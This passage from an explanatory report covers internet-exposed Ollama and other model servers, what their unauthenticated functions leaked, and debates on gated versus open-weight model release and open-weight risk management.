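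That total is much larger than the number of language models open to strangers. It includes 24,531 Jupyter notebooks, which are a general programming tool. Many of the services also refuse requests from people who haven't logged in. The number of separate machines is unclear, since 6,206 services under one web domain shared two internet addresses.

To test what was exposed, the researchers collected 158 functions from the software's documentation and sent requests to them without logging in. About 15% of the 155,423 Ollama servers answered at least one request, compared with 0.02% of the servers running Open WebUI, a chat interface. The table shows how many Ollama servers answered requests to some of these functions.

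| Function | Servers that responded | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Report the software version | 22,503 | 14.48% |
| List the models now running | 22,375 | 14.40% |
| List the installed models | 7,001 | 4.50% |
| Copy a model | 1,986 | 1.28% |
| Delete a model | 306 | 0.20% |
| Generate text from a prompt | 299 | 0.19% |

Most of the exposed servers leaked information, but only about 300 responded to a request for text. The number able to generate text could be higher, because Ollama needs the name of an installed model, and a standard test request may fail on a server that would respond if the request named the right one. A response from the deletion function doesn't prove that a deletion would have succeeded.

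Much higher figures are in circulation. The preprint *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) reported that, in a sample of 384 Ollama servers, 80% responded and 57% generated text. The published version reports the same number of responding servers, 309, but from a sample of 877, or 35%. After excluding stock replies with no real content, it reports 15%, close to the result for all 155,423 servers. The published abstract still mentions the 35%.

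An exposed server gives an attacker free computing power and some anonymity. It doesn't give them a more capable model than they could download, although one server in the paper offered a version of Llama 3.1 labelled "uncensored". The server's owner and users are more likely to be harmed. About 10.5% of servers running ComfyUI, a tool used mainly for generating images, let strangers see a history of earlier jobs. More than 40% of all the services used unencrypted connections, so someone on the same network path could read or alter the traffic.

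### Degrees of release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of release: fully closed, gradual or staged release, hosted access through an application, access through an API, downloadable weights, and full openness, which includes material such as training data and code.

Shevlane's 2022 paper *Structured Access* argues for an approach in the middle of this range. A developer keeps control of the system and lets people use it, but limits what they can do with it and how far they can modify or copy it. The aim is to spread the safe uses of a model without spreading the dangerous ones.

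Besides choosing between an application and an API, providers now restrict some models to approved customers. Anthropic makes Claude Fable 5.2 generally available but offers Claude Mythos 5.2, which has the same capabilities, only to organisations it has verified. Google Cloud requires approval to use a version of Gemini 4 Neon for defensive cybersecurity. Providers can later lift these restrictions, as Google Cloud did in November for AlphaGenome, a model that analyses DNA.

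A developer can release a model's weights later but can't recall them once they are out, which is a good reason to begin with restricted access when the risks are unclear. But a company that restricts access by checking its customers' identities also decides who may do security research with its best model, and a small laboratory or a researcher in a poor country may find approval hard to get. The company also earns money from keeping its weights private, so outsiders have reason to ask for evidence when it says it does so for safety.

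### Proposals for managing open-weight risk

Casper and colleagues returned to the subject in 2025 with *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. They accept that open models allow more independent research and testing, but note that people can modify them at will, use them without oversight and spread them irreversibly. The paper lists 16 unsolved technical problems in training data, training methods, evaluation, deployment and monitoring after release.

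Progress on these has been uneven. Filtering of the training data, for instance, has held up better so far than training that resists tampering.

Some improvements to deployment are easier. Hou and colleagues recommend that server software accept only local connections by default and require a login for sensitive functions. These changes would protect careless owners, but not people harmed by an owner's deliberate misuse.

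Monitoring like that done by 10a Labs can help a repository decide what to remove, and help a developer decide whether and how to publish its next model. Casper and colleagues also want developers to be open about their methods and evaluations as well as their weights, so others can check whether a safeguard works before they rely on it.
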